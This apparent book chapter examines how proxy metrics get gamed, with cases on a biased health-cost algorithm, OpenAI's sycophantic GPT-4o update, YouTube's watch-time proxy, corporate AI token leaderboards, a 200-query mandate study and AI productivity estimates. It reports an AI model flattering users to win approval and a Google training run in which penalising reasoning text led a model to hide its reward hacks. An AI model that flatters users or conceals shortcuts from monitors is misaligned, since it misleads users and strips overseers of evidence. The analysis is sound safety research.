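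When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. By one measure, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted costs and predicted health, without changing the rest of the algorithm. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

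That result comes from a test on past data and doesn't show how many patients later received different care. The new label is also a proxy. Doctors can record a chronic condition only in someone they have seen, so patients who get less care may have more undiagnosed illness. Counting diagnoses would then miss some of the bias. The laboratory results provide a partial check, but only for patients who had the tests.

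The cost-based version the study examined is no longer used, but it had consequences for regulation. In October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm. They told the company to stop using it unless it could show that the algorithm didn't discriminate. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule requiring health organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by tools that support decisions about patients' care.

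### Users' approval as a reward signal

A reward signal can have a more active effect than the health algorithm's predictions, because it changes how a model behaves towards its users. Those predictions didn't change how ill anyone was, and nobody intended the algorithm to treat illness and spending differently.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, some of them for deeply personal advice. OpenAI explained the failure first in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then in a more detailed account the same week.

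OpenAI's stated goal was for ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and make decisions. One proxy for this was the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users can give a response. These ratings are useful because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a rating mostly records how a person felt about an answer soon after reading it. A user told that a risky business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up months before the plan fails. The rating does not measure whether the advice was honest or helped in the end.

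OpenAI was already training its models on several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the responses. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model handled memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

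A signal can lose influence this way without changing. Suppose a user asks about the risky business plan, and the two reward signals rate a frank response and a flattering one as follows.

| | Main signal | User approval | Total with 20% weight on approval | Total with 40% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank response | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering response | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

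The main signal always scores the frank response higher. But once user approval has more than a third of the weight, the flattering response gets the higher total, and training makes it more likely. This abrupt switch helps explain how several modest improvements could add up to a large change in behaviour.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It didn't publish the real weights, or results for a model trained without the new signal, so it's uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it put more emphasis on how the signals worked together. Long-term satisfaction may be a better proxy, but a person could be happy with a flattering chatbot for a long time.

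OpenAI's checks before the launch did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed tests that don't involve users, generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

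The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users. The metrics included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results suggested that people liked the update. But the test measured much the same thing as the training signal, which is partly why the two agreed. If training on thumbs ratings had led the model to win approval by flattery, the flattery would also have raised its A/B scores.

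Experts at OpenAI also talked to the model before launch. Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update, which had good test results, despite these impressions and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The decision looks worse in hindsight than it probably did at the time, since a company would release very few updates if it delayed every one that seemed odd to somebody. But the testers were the only check that didn't depend on a fixed set of tests or on users' approval, so their unease deserved more than equal weight. OpenAI could have asked them for examples and written a quick test for whatever they found.

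The problem became clear after about two days of monitoring following the release. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let some users opt in to trying updates early. It also committed to blocking launches when qualitative evidence indicates problems such as deception or unreliability, even if A/B results look good.

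The new tests will need to cover a wide range of situations. Ulurmak and Kurban report that sycophancy varies with the task, the preference data and the training method. A model might give the correct answer when a user insists that 2 + 2 = 5 and still produce a reply that supports quitting a job on impulse.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text for signs of gaming, such as a coding model's plan to return the value a test expects without fixing the bug. They call such shortcuts reward hacks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

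The penalty was meant to make the model take fewer shortcuts, but it depended on what the model wrote about them, so it missed any shortcut the model took without comment. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, while the features of the model's solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

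If those features reflect the number of hacks reasonably well, the percentages imply roughly the following for every 100 initial hacks.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |

On these figures, silent hacks quadrupled while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. The word count fell much further, by 61%, because a model can mention a hack more briefly or in different terms. Anyone using the word count to measure hacking would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half, when it had apparently risen by a quarter.

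At the start of training, the model's reasoning was good evidence of hacking because it mentioned almost nine in ten hacks. That link was the kind of regularity Goodhart described, and the penalty put pressure on it. Suppose an honest attempt at a task passes the tests 40% of the time and a shortcut always passes. A pass earns a reward of 1, and mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning reduces the reward by 0.8.

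| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.2 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | 1.0 |

The penalty makes honest work more rewarding than an open shortcut. But a silent shortcut still earns the most, and a larger penalty wouldn't change that. The model already took some shortcuts silently, so training had examples to reinforce. Training only has to make the more rewarding combinations of reasoning and answer more likely; the model doesn't need to plan to deceive anyone. Stopping the run earlier would have limited the shift toward silent shortcuts without removing its cause.

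In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. The evidence that the penalty increased actual hacking is weaker, because models can discover more shortcuts during training for other reasons. Both findings rest on small-scale evidence, since the affected run was an existing small one that wasn't part of any production model.

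Google presents the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Under this policy, the company gives up a direct way to discourage bad plans that it can see. But penalising the reasoning can remove the evidence faster than the behaviour, and developers then lose a way to find the hacks that remain.

Other models may be able to hide more in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A high score shows that a model can control its reasoning text, but doesn't show that it tends to use this ability to conceal shortcuts.

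### Watch time and satisfaction

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts that people see next, usually learn from what people do because few users say whether they are satisfied. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, described the proxies the company had used in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). YouTube first relied on clicks, but people also click on misleading titles and then leave. In 2012 it began to use watch time, which penalises videos that viewers soon stop watching.

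Watch time doesn't measure whether people are glad they watched. Someone who stays up until 3 a.m. watching clips may add hours to the total and regret it the next day. YouTube later began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted time as valuable only if the video got four or five. It trained a model on the answers to predict how other viewers would respond. The resulting signal tracks satisfaction more closely, but it still depends on who answers the surveys and how accurate the model is.

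Researchers disagree about how much harm ranking by engagement does. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. They found that most viewing of these channels came from a small group who already held resentful views, and that people who didn't subscribe to the channels rarely saw recommendations for them. This is evidence against the common worry that YouTube leads ordinary viewers towards extremist videos. But YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, so the study can't rule out a larger effect before then.

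Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested a different remedy in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation didn't measurably change. The experiment compared engagement ranking with no ranking, and the chronological feeds contained more material from untrustworthy sources, so the result is weak evidence about ranking by a better signal.

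More recent experiments have tried other signals. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 American presidential campaign. For ten days, some participants saw fewer posts expressing hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic behaviour, and others saw more. On a 100-point scale, feelings towards the other party became about two points warmer in the first group and about two points colder in the second. This shows that ranking can affect attitudes, but the change was small, and the experiment doesn't establish how long it lasts.

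Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) addressed satisfaction more directly in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They asked Twitter users about posts chosen by the platform's engagement-based algorithm and posts from a chronological feed. The algorithm showed users more angry and hostile political posts than the chronological feed did, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell. But this ranking may also have shown people less from the other side of politics, a loss that stated preferences don't measure.

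## Targets for employees' use of AI

Employees also respond to targets, often knowing that what they do to meet them doesn't help their employer. In 2025 and 2026, many companies began measuring how much their staff used AI. Some ranked employees by their usage, and at least one fined those who used it too little.

### Why firms count tokens, queries and users

A company that pays for AI tools wants better work from its staff, or the same work sooner. In a memo made public in October, Amazon's engineering leaders explained why they had measured something else (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). They would prefer to judge people by long-term outcomes, but these arrive late, are difficult to measure and hard to separate from everything else happening in the business. In some cases, Amazon had therefore counted inputs, such as tokens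 and the adoption of AI tools, or throughput, such as code changes and reviews.

Vendors bill by the token, so records of token use usually exist already. Managers can also use the counts to push employees who would otherwise ignore the tools. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, that people are rigid in how they work and that most won't try something new without an incentive.

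Some executives treat heavy AI use as a sign of productivity in itself. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". Huang has a financial interest in heavy use, since Nvidia sells the chips that generate the tokens. Bosworth's example is also little evidence of what heavy use does for other employees, because it describes only his best engineer.

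A count of active users shows whether someone used a tool during some period, but not how much or for what. A count of queries shows how often they used it, and a count of tokens shows how much text the models processed. None of these counts depends on whether the answers were any good. Suppose one engineer at the software company points the assistant to the faulty file and gets a working fix using 50,000 tokens. Another gives it the whole codebase, abandons three attempts and uses 2 million tokens, scoring 40 times as high on the token count.

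The counts also miss work that involves little AI and the work that AI output creates for other people. In LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026), Ankit Jain, founder of The Hangar, says that engineers spend much of their time deciding what to build, reviewing designs and helping colleagues who are stuck. He adds that tokens are cheap to generate, but people have to review the output.

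Many people working under these metrics distrust them. In a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 58% of respondents said their organisation measured AI's impact by token use. Some 57% considered this ineffective for gauging real value, and only 19% effective. If these are shares of the same respondents, at least 15% work for organisations that use a measure they think doesn't work. LeadDev's article gives no sample size, and the respondents were reporting opinions, so the figures are better evidence of distrust than of how well token counts measure value.

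### The leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

Tokenmaxxing, the practice of using as many tokens as possible to look productive, became widely known in April 2026 through a ranking at Meta. An employee had built the ranking independently and named it "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. It tracked more than 85,000 employees, listed the 250 who used the most tokens and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". In one 30-day period, employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in total, and the top user used 281 billion.

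Nobody outside Meta knows what this cost. Munis calculates that at $5 per million tokens, the top user alone could have cost the company over $1.4 million. In the newsletter *The Pulse*, Gergely estimates the total at $900 million using list prices. At Munis's rate, it would be about $300 million, and Meta probably gets a discount.

The dashboard closed two days after the news site The Information reported on it. According to a closing notice, data from it had got out of the company. Meta told Munis that the employee had taken it down voluntarily, not at the company's request. Gergely suggests that Meta removed it after realising how much waste it caused, and LeadDev gives a similar explanation. The notice and Meta's statement are the most direct evidence, and neither mentions waste.

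The evidence of what employees did to climb the ranking comes mainly from their own accounts. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that many developers were running agents that used huge numbers of tokens to little effect, and that people at the top of the ranking were producing throwaway work. One said that careless AI-written code had contributed to some outages. A long-serving engineer suspected that Meta wanted the usage itself, because records of engineers working with AI could help train its next coding model. If so, token use was much closer to the company's goal than it seemed. But this is one person's guess, and it fits poorly with the fact that an employee built the dashboard independently.

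The ranking was unofficial, but Meta's official incentives also encouraged AI use. The company had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January it introduced bonuses of 200% or more for the highest performers. It also had a separate official dashboard of software engineers' token use.

Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank, scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. It is unclear who built it. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Amazon described it as a beta dashboard that was never a formal or approved tool. Employees told the *Financial Times* that some of them were giving AI agents pointless tasks to climb the ranking, which used computing capacity that Amazon had to pay for. Amazon then closed the leaderboard. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov,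 2026) dates the closure to May, but Tilo dates the episode to June. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff: "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." His message suggests that managers believed the reports, but there is no public estimate of how many people inflated their scores.

Amazon had assured employees that their token use would not affect performance reviews. Several employees told the *Financial Times* they thought managers were watching it anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. A metric can act as a target without any formal reward if people expect to be judged by it.

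A fairly new engineer at Microsoft told Gergely that they were worried about job security and didn't want to appear to use too little AI. To raise their usage numbers, they asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, prototyped features they had no intention of building, and gave agents tasks that would have been quicker to do by hand.

According to an engineer, Salesforce showed its developers a minimum expected spend, recently $170 a month across two coding tools, and let them look up what any colleague had spent. Many developers worked out the average and aimed slightly above it. A whole team can't stay above its own average, and trying to do so pushes the average up. If everyone on a team spends 10% more each month than the previous month's average, that average rises from $200 to about $630 in a year, even if nobody needs the extra tokens.

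Gergely's counter-example is Shopify, which had a token leaderboard in 2025. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, spoke to the heaviest users to find out what they were doing, and later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so people wouldn't compete to top it. Thawar says the approach worked, but it doesn't seem to have stopped employees from passing work on to others. In September 2026, Shopify's chief executive complained of "slop grenades", meaning AI-written emails and code that colleagues have to review.

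### A quota of 200 queries

Such accounts show that gaming happens, but not how common it is or what it displaces. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) had much better evidence in *When Less Is More*, because they could read every query that employees made to meet a target.

On March 1, 2025, a Chinese medical device company, called MedTech Corp. in the study, gave its roughly 5,000 non-production employees an AI assistant fine-tuned on the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to put together a customer profile and a sales pitch in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes of manual searching. Even so, only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month.

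On March 31, the company ordered these employees to make at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target received a warning the first time and faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they missed it again. By the end of April, 46% of employees had used the assistant at least once, and by the end of June, 59.1% had. The mandate probably caused most of this increase, given how abruptly it began. But the mandate applied to every branch at once, so the researchers had no comparison group and can't say how many people would have started anyway.

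Among employee-months (one employee in one month) with any use under this target, 12% had exactly 200 queries and 95% had no more than 220. Use also rose towards the deadline, from about 3% of the month's queries on each working day in the first half of the month to 7–8% on each of the last few days. People who used the assistant only when their work called for it would have had no reason to stop at 200 queries or to use it most at the end of the month.

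To find out what people were asking, the researchers ran each query through a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, along with the employee's position, branch and department. The model sorted queries into three groups:

- clearly work-related, such as how to plan a trial batch for a new production line
- generic or weakly work-related, such as a problem with spreadsheet columns
- personal or off-task, such as whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish

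It did not receive the date of the query, the target in force or the employee's results, so these could not influence its labels. A separate check flagged any query identical to one the same employee had made earlier that month. Repeated and off-task queries together made up 31% of all queries under the 200-query target.

Three people also labelled 1,000 random queries. The model's agreement with their majority verdict, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.815, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is strong evidence that the model judged relevance much as people do, but relevance is only a proxy for useful work. The rules classify a query as clearly work-related if it contains a single term from the employee's field, so somebody could type a product name, ignore the answer and add a "good" query to the data. Rewording a question slightly would also get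 past the check for repeats. Some people, however, repeat a question because they hope for a better answer, and an off-task question may help a beginner learn what the tool can do. The researchers point out that repeats clustered near the deadline and became rarer when the target fell, as you would expect if employees were gaming the target. The true share of filler could well be higher than 31%.

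### What disappeared when the target fell

Branches reported that employees found 200 queries a month time-consuming and difficult. In July 2025, headquarters lowered the target to 100 without having looked at the queries. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July, eight later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December.

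This confusion gave the researchers a comparison group. They could set employees whose branch had switched against employees in the same month whose branch hadn't. Their equation is

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βLⱼₜ + εᵢₜ.

Y is an outcome, such as the number of queries, for employee i in month t. The term α captures whatever is constant about that employee, and λ captures whatever affected the whole company that month. L is 1 if the employee's branch, j, has switched to the lower target and 0 if it hasn't. β is the average effect of switching, and ε is the unexplained remainder. For example, if queries fell by 35 per person in branches that switched and by 6 in the others over the same months, the estimated effect would be a fall of 29 queries per person.

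| Outcome | Effect of the lower target, per employee-month | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.69 | −42.93 to −16.91 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −25.97 | −33.07 to −18.99 |
| Non-repeated, work-related queries | −2.72 | −14.23 to 7.48 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | about +7% | about +1% to +15% |

Total queries fell by 30% relative to the average, and repeated or off-task queries made up about nine-tenths of the fall. The most specific work queries, about a particular product and a particular customer or problem, rose by 11.5 a month. The loss of useful queries may have been somewhat larger than the table shows. When the researchers allowed each branch its own trend over time, work-related queries fell by 8.68, and repeated or off-task queries made up only about 73% of the decline.

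The small average change in work-related queries also combines two larger changes in opposite directions. Employees who had made between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old target cut their use by about 59 queries a month, about 20 of which were work-related and not repeated. Everyone else made about 14 more work-related queries a month and 13 fewer repeated or off-task ones. The 20 lost queries may have been filler that looked like work, or the quota may have been sustaining some useful habits. The logs don't show which, because they don't record whether anyone used the answers.

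Gaming continued at the lower level. In 11% of active employee-months, people made exactly 100 queries, and 18% of queries were still repeated or off-task. But in a quarter of active employee-months, people now made more than 110 queries, so the target no longer determined how much they used the tool.

These estimates are causal if the branches that switched would otherwise have changed in the same way as those that didn't. Branches weren't assigned at random, and a branch that acted quickly on the memo might have been changing other things too. But the two groups were similar beforehand, branches' earlier characteristics didn't predict when they switched, and AI use and sales showed no sign of diverging before the change. The case that switching caused the estimated difference in query counts is strong.

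The sales result deserves more caution. It comes from more than 500 salespeople, but they worked in only eight branches. Leaving out any one branch made little difference to the result. However, an effect of 7% is surprisingly large given that salespeople made only about 30 fewer queries a month, which saves just an hour a month even at two minutes per query.

The study's own correlations also suggest a smaller effect. Each repeated or off-task query was associated with about 0.025% lower sales, and each work-related query with about 0.018% higher sales. Salespeople made about 28 fewer queries of the first kind and two fewer of the second, which implies a gain of only about 0.7%. Gong and colleagues suggest that the lower target may also have relieved an end-of-month rush that crowded out selling, but they can't separate the possible explanations. It is fairly safe to conclude that the drop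 in queries did not hurt sales, but much less certain how much it helped.

The study compares 200 queries with 100 and neither with zero, so it doesn't show that the company should never have set a target. Jain thinks the mistake with the leaderboards was to use "an onboarding metric" for managing performance, which fits both halves of the evidence. A quota can get people to open a tool for the first time, and a query count measures that accurately. The count is much worse at showing whether they have found a use for the tool. The researchers saw sales figures only for salespeople, so the effects on research, technical support and administration remain unknown.

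### Amazon's defence of flawed metrics

In an October memo accompanying a new description of the software engineer's role, Amazon's engineering leaders defend usage metrics despite their flaws. They call token use, tool adoption and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" because they are "disconnected from what matters", and warn that using them as targets could raise costs and make software needlessly complex. But they report that the metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and expect this to continue for some time. According to the memo, as quoted by Tilo, the teams that have embraced AI most are delivering more, while people who neither adopt AI nor raise their output are falling behind. The leaders conclude that engineers and managers may use the metrics, "with care and judgement", when thinking about careers and the performance of their organisations.

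The correlation may well be real, though outsiders can't check it without Amazon's internal data. Amazon also sells AI tools, and Terkowitz presents the new role as a model for its customers. If the correlation holds, token counts can help a manager guess which teams are doing well now, but it doesn't follow that a team would deliver more if it used more tokens. Strong engineers may adopt new tools sooner, and busy teams have more work to give those tools. Teams writing new software may find AI easier to use than teams maintaining old systems. If the "outputs that matter" include the number of code changes, the correlation is partly automatic, because agents that use tokens to write code produce more changes.

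A correlation observed under mild pressure also says little about what would happen under stronger pressure. Suppose that an engineer's token count is the sum of useful tokens, U, and filler, F, and that the engineer's output depends only on U. If U and F are unrelated, the correlation between the count and useful work is

1 / √(1 + r²),

where r is the spread of F across engineers divided by the spread of U. While filler varies half as much as useful work, the correlation is about 0.89, and anyone could fairly say that the metric correlates well. If a leaderboard leads some people to generate so much filler that it varies twice as much as useful work, the correlation falls to about 0.45. A strict quota can eliminate it. Three employees with 40, 90 and 160 useful queries a month would all record 200, and the count would no longer distinguish between them.

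Something like this seems to have happened at MedTech Corp., where Gong and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between a salesperson's total queries in a month and that month's sales. Work-related queries were associated with higher sales and repeated or off-task queries with lower sales, so the total concealed both relationships. MedTech's quota was backed by fines, which is much harsher than anything known about Amazon, so the finding doesn't refute the memo. But it does show that how well a usage count tracks results depends partly on how hard managers push employees to raise it.

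### Looking at the extremes

Amazon advises managers to find out why those around the 10th percentile of AI adoption aren't using it effectively, and to check whether those around the 90th are delivering enough to justify their heavy use. Tilo and Sina's *重磅｜亚马逊更新工程师标准，AI领导力也要升级* (2026) takes the percentiles to refer to teams, while Osmonbekov takes them to refer to people within a team. The difference matters because individuals have less reason to inflate their AI use if managers examine it only for whole teams.

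This is a better use of the metric than a ranking, because managers use the number to decide where to look and then have to collect the evidence it omits. Sina notes that the memo supports this advice by citing Jeff Bezos's 2016 letter to shareholders, in which he urges companies to study individual cases instead of relying on survey averages. The leaders also expect managers to have done real work with AI tools, and to be able to describe a task where AI helped and one where it didn't. Managers with this experience are more likely to recognise filler.

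Employees can still escape attention under this approach by padding their counts, because somebody is always at the 10th percentile however much everyone uses AI. The developers at Salesforce who aimed slightly above average would trigger neither check. Deciding whether heavy users deliver enough also requires a measure of delivery, which Amazon said was hard to obtain. A manager short of time may count code changes instead.

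The memo tells engineers that if current AI tools don't help their work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and asks them to document the reasons and take them to their manager. Neely (2026), a consultant, objects in the commentary *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that Amazon welcomes such reports while watching for the people most likely to make them. Engineers who fear being seen as laggards may say nothing, and senior managers would then hear mostly good news. This risk depends largely on whether the figures affect promotions, and according to Tilo, the memo doesn't say whether formal reviews use them.

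Amazon has kept a target of having more than 80% of its developers use AI each week. Developers have little reason to waste tokens to meet it, since a single use may be enough to count, but for the same reason the target shows little about whether the tools help. Amazon has also adopted a measure called "normalised deployments". Tilo describes it as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, and the Miami Herald as measuring AI-assisted code that actually ships. On either description, it tracks useful work more closely than a token count does, because a prototype that an engineer throws away doesn't count. The measure could still rise if engineers split their work into smaller releases, or used AI for changes they could have made faster by hand.

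## Measuring how much AI speeds up work

To find out how much AI speeds up its engineers, a company would have to compare the useful work they do with what they would have done in the same months without AI. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so four measures are common substitutes, and each handles the missing comparison differently.

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out | Likely error |
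|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of code | Code per engineer, against an earlier period | Whether anyone needed the code, and all other work | Too high |
| Workers' estimates | How much faster people believe they are | What they would really have done without AI | Too high |
| Controlled trials | Time per task with and without AI | Tasks and people that stay out of the trial | Too low by 2026 |
| Task length | How long people need for tasks a model can do alone | Work that is hard to score, and the time people spend checking | Too high, if read as a guide to ordinary work |

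### Lines of code at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. However, the report's introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025. Including 2025 raises the baseline, because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and climbed during 2025.

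In a securities filing in October, Anthropic reported that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If this figure and the June one count the same thing, output rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. But they may count different things, since the June figure covers merged code and the October one covers code "contributed". Estimates of Claude's share of code also depend on what is counted. In June, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at over 80%, while its leaders had publicly said 90% or more, a figure that included scripts and experimental code.

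Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. It also says that it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which makes deliberate padding less likely than on the token leaderboards. But even without padding, a line count can become a worse measure of productivity. Engineers who had to type every line mostly wrote code that seemed worth the hours, and they have much less reason to be selective once a model can write it in minutes.

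Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. The analysis is Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with it. In the simplest version, output is

Y = C^β × N^(1−β),

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI helps only with coding, N stays the same and output rises by a factor of M^β, where M is the increase in code. With β at one half and M at 8, the gain is √8, or about 2.8.

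This version assumes a particular value for the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If σ were zero, research would need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would then free only the half of the week that coding used to take, so researchers could at most double their output of both. An eightfold rise in code rules that case out, provided the new code is comparable to the old. Kwa finds that the estimated gain hardly changes for σ between 0.5 and 2.

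That stability depends on the figure being eight, because the effect of σ roughly cancels when M is near 7.4 but not when it is 45. The last column below shows the result of applying Kwa's equations to the October figure.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain in output if code rises 8 times | Gain in output if code rises 45 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 12.2 |

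We can therefore infer less about research output from the larger figure than we could from the smaller one. Records of how researchers spend their time would narrow the range, because with a 45-fold rise, the top row implies that they now spend about 4% of their time coding, and the bottom row about 96%.

These estimates treat a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line in 2024. In METR's 2025 trial of AI tools, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold rise in lines is equivalent to a rise of about 4.4 times. In a version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, the gain in output then falls to about twofold. People also use AI to write code they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming the dependencies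 between a project's tasks and completely reworking a project's statistics for one sanity check.

Kwa's central estimate is still a gain of about 2.5 times. It rests on the assumption that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, which Kwa calls "somewhat dubious", partly because writing code with AI is fun. The estimate also leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding, which could make it too low.

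The pace of AI progress depends on computing power as well as labour, so it need not rise as much as researchers' output. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which multiplying labour by 2.83 makes overall research and development (R&D) 1.77 times as fast. An eightfold rise in code, a near-tripling of researchers' output and a less than twofold increase in the pace of progress could therefore all be true at once.

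In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This figure does not measure speed. If the 26% were a share of working hours and Claude needed no supervision, staff could finish everything in 74% of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. Supervision would reduce that speedup, and AI help with the other 74% of the work would increase it.

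The ratings behind the 26% could be biased in Claude's favour because they came from Anthropic's own models. The June report partially checks a Claude judge in a different test, which compared researchers' next steps in a session with what a model would have done. The judge preferred the best model's suggestion in 64% of 129 cases chosen because the researcher had taken a detour, but preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time when the researcher's step had been strong. That judge evidently didn't favour models regardless of how good the researcher's step was, but the check doesn't cover the September ratings.

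### What workers believe

Surveys can cover work that a count of code leaves out. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have considered the question carefully.

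METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. It asked them to compare how long their work took with how long it would have taken without AI, and separately asked how much more valuable AI made their work to themselves, their team or its leaders. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how the question was worded.

Both answers can be correct. Suppose an engineer at the software company spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week fixing bugs with AI at 1.5 times the old speed, doing work that would have taken 45 hours without it. The engineer spends the other ten hours building dashboards that would have taken 75 hours by hand. The whole week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the engineer worked three times as fast. But without AI, nobody would have built the dashboards. If they are worth as much to the company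 as 15 hours of unaided bug fixing, the week's work is worth 60 hours of unaided bug fixing instead of 40, or 1.5 times as much.

METR suspects that people asked about their productivity tend to think of speed, which would make their answers too high as estimates of value. Answers to questions about value may be too high as well. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could find public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in an earlier METR trial had misjudged themselves. They might also be overcorrecting, or doing work that suits AI less well.

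The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. METR recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the workers themselves. It also suggests offering people money to give up AI for a month and, with some probability, actually taking it away, which would make exaggeration costly.

### Trials with and without AI

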